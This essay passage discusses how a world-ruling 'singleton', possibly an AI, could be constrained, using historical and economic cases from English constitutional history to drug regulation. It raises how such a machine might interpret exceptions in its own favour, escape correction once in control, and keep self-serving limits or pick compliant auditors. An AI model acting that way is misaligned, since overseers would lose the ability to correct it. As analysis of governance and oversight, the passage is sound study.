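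Research on dictatorships also suggests that rules need people to enforce them. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions restrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state, and so strengthen potential challengers. *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (2024) argues that a constitution works by giving people reasons to oppose a leader who breaks it.

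*The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) describes how officials can act as a check on a ruler. They may be slow to carry out an illegal order because they fear punishment once the ruler has gone, so the ruler may prefer a legal policy that they will carry out properly. This check could not restrain a singleton whose staff expected it to last forever, or one that used machines with no such fear.

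A world republic could supply its own enforcers. After 1688, the highest authority in England was the king and Parliament together, and each could obstruct the other. A republic might likewise have an executive that depended on an assembly for money, and judges whom neither could dismiss. An official who broke the rules could then lose power, even though no outsider could threaten the republic as a whole.

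This protection fails if the parts agree to break the rules. In 1716 Britain's Parliament extended the maximum time between elections from three years to seven and applied the change to its own members. If all the branches of a world republic did something similar, its citizens would have to stop them without outside help.

### A machine that keeps its word

A benevolent singleton might want to bind itself for everyone's benefit. *The Political Coase Theorem*, by Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, reports a laboratory experiment in which people reached better outcomes overall when they had more ways to commit. But an experimenter can enforce players' commitments, and nobody could enforce a singleton's.

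A machine might not need an enforcer if people could read its program and see that it would keep its promises. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a one-off game where both would normally cheat. Each cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise. A programmer who changed one program to cheat would therefore make the other cheat too.

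People could not retaliate against a singleton so directly, but they could decline to invest in anything that depended on its word. A benevolent singleton would therefore gain from a program people could read and trust. Fixed goals wouldn't earn that trust, since Kydland and Prescott's government had fixed goals and still had reason to break its promises. The designers would have to build in the promise itself, so that the singleton kept its word even when breaking it would do more good.

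Whoever binds the machine to a promise would need to choose it carefully, because a machine that could never break a promise could not correct one that turned out to be harmful. They could include exceptions, but the machine might then decide that an exception applied whenever that served its goals.

People may also learn less than they need to from reading the program. Present AI systems store what they have learned in billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Inspectors would also need to know that the version they examined was the one in charge. If they found a fault after the machine had taken control, no independent body would have the power to make the machine correct it. Inspection would therefore be most useful while people could still refuse to switch the machine on.

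### Nobody to compare with

An overseer could keep every promise and still set limits that are too tight. That mistake is harder to notice than a factory explosion, because people don't see the medicine that nobody was allowed to develop. Today they can often see what they are missing by looking at another country. In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared new medicines in the United States and Britain and found that many useful ones had reached British patients first. Americans began to ask whether their rules, which Congress had tightened in 1962, were too strict.

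Foreign experience can also show that a strict rule was right. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries prescribed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. An American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. A single licensing authority for the whole world would have made the same decision everywhere, leaving no other country's results to learn from.

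A singleton could compare itself with the world before it took power, but the comparison would become less useful over time. If invention slowed after a century, the singleton could say that people had already made the easy discoveries, and it might be right. If it were wrong, its staff might not correct it. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators tend to end up in an "informational vacuum", because the bodies that should inform them fail to do so. A machine with its own sensors might avoid false reports, but it still could not detect inventions that nobody had made.

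The overseer could put a sunset clause in each limit, so that it would expire unless somebody renewed it. This worked for Parliament's tax grants because the king wanted the money and Parliament could refuse it. It works less well when the people who imposed a limit also decide whether to keep it. In 2001 the US Congress set an expiry date for 16 sections of the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. A stronger clause would let a limit continue only if a separate body, such as an assembly of the regions, voted to renew it.

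That body would still need evidence, and the overseer could provide some by exempting a few control regions from a limit. Suppose lifting a limit would raise growth by half a percentage point a year, but luck typically moves a region's growth by about two points from one year to the next. Distinguishing the effect from luck with reasonable confidence would take about 64 years with one control region, but could take about four years with sixteen if luck affected each region independently.

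A large, patient singleton could run such trials better than any current government if it avoided the biases in China's experiments. But it could not safely test the limits that protected its supremacy, such as a ban on private armies, and it would have a selfish reason to make those limits too strict.

Independent auditors could check whether bans are broader than necessary. They could require the overseer to explain how a banned product would threaten it, and publish the answer so that others could suggest a narrower ban. They might find, for instance, that hospitals could use encryption safely even if private armies could not. But some of the evidence would concern real weaknesses in the singleton's defences, which it would want to keep secret. Auditors who saw that evidence could become a threat themselves, so the overseer would have a reason to choose people it trusted to agree with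 it.
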